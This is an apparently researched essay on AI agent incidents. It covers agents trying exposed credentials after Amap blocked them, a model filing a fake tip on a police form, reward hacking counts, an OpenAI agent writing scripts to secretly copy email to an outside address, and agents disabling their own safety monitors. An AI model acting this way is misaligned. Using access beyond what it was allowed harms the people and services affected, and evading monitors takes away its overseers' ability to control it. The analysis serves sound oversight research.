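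Something similar happened in China. Between 28 September and 8 October, investigators recorded more than 2,600 attempts by agents on Tencent's cloud service to get information from Amap, Alibaba's navigation service. TechRadar's *Thanks again for your help!* reports that the agents mostly sought trivial facts, such as how many entrances a building has. When Amap blocked them, some tried exposed credentials or systems not meant for the public. The investigators couldn't establish which models were involved. Tencent attributed the activity to external model testing and said it had found no confirmed intrusion. The investigators also hid a text on a web page inviting agents to send them questions. One agent replied, refused to reveal details of its system for security reasons, and thanked the investigators for confirming six map labels. There is little sign in this of hostility or of any aim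 beyond finishing the list.

The Associated Press reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was assigned to make up sample tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the form to say that it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. The model treated a real form as material for an exercise, without taking into account the detective or the family the tip could affect. It had met no obstacle and was not trying to get around one.

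### How often it happens

There are now too many incidents to describe one by one. thezvi, in *What Also Happened*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are together investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, and quotes OpenAI as saying it had notified dozens of outside organisations. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a post on LessWrong, reports a collection of more than three thousand examples of reward hacking in real use, from small nuisances to losses of thousands of dollars.

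These counts cannot be converted into rates because the companies have not published the number of runs they searched. Thirty thousand incidents would be one in a thousand runs if the companies searched 30 million, which would alarm any business that runs agents daily, but only one in a million if they searched 30 billion. "Incident" also covers anything from an unwanted comment on a wiki to a break-in. Much of what OpenAI has reviewed took place during training and evaluation, where it may have given agents harder tasks and looser limits than customers do. Collections of examples are also skewed because people send in the striking ones.

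AISI says there is no clear indication of activity like its own incident outside tests. This is somewhat reassuring, but ordinary users rarely read their agents' records, and onyxdigital reports that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed anything themselves.

Measuring the rate directly would not be especially difficult. With its customers' consent, a company could have people check a random sample of ordinary runs for unauthorised actions. If they found none in 30,000 runs, the company could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about one in 10,000. A service with a million daily runs could still have up to about a hundred cases a day, so the severity of each case would matter as much as the number. Until someone publishes such a figure, claims that this behaviour is common in everyday use, or that it is confined to tests, are guesses.

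### Scripts that nobody asked for

In nearly all these cases, one can see how the agent's behavior could have helped with its task. A case that OpenAI disclosed in November is harder to explain. It is part of a series of public misalignment reports that the company began in September with six incidents, which Forlini (2026) covered in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.

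*OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* (Schock, 2026) summarises the report about an internal research model that OpenAI was training with reinforcement learning. The agent's task was to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, the harness condensed the record of the work to save space. The agent then started looking for a script about vehicle costs, which the user had never mentioned. When it didn't find one, it proposed writing its own helper program and produced scripts that would secretly add an outside address to outgoing email. In its reasoning it called the recipient an "attacker". It carried on even after seeing the real task again. According to OpenAI, the agent never ran the scripts, no email went out and no customer was affected. The headline *OpenAIs KI-Agent versucht, Mails an Dritte weiterzuleiten* (2026), which says that the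 agent tried to forward emails to third parties, therefore overstates what happened.

Task pressure doesn't obviously explain this. A document about fitness is easy to write, and copying someone's email to a stranger doesn't improve it. No instruction explains the scripts either, so the case meets one of the conditions for a goal of the agent's own. The case may also partly meet the persistence condition, since the agent continued after seeing the real task.

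It seems more likely that the agent lost track of its task and drifted into acting out a security exercise. It went astray just after the harness had replaced its record of the work with a summary. If the summary was garbled or incomplete, the model had to guess what it had been doing, and language models fill such gaps with something plausible. Email attacks are a common subject in writing on computer security, and presumably in the training of agents meant to resist them. The word "attacker" fits this explanation, because a model acting out a security exercise would use it, while a system secretly trying to pass on somebody's email would have little reason to describe its own accomplice that way. The mishap would then resemble the scattered errors that Hägele and colleagues found in long runs.

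That explanation is incomplete, because the agent should have dropped the scripts once it could see the real task again. In October, OpenAI also reported that two agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company has no "satisfying explanation" for their behavior yet.

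A single strange run is also weak evidence of a lasting aim. An event with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt should happen about five times in a training process as long as that of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The email scripts would be much more worrying if similar ones appeared in runs with unrelated tasks and no damaged summary beforehand, especially if they kept sending the mail to the same address. OpenAI could check this by restarting the agent many times from the same condensed record and many times from the full one. If the scripts appeared only after the condensed record, the problem would mainly be how the harness handles memory.
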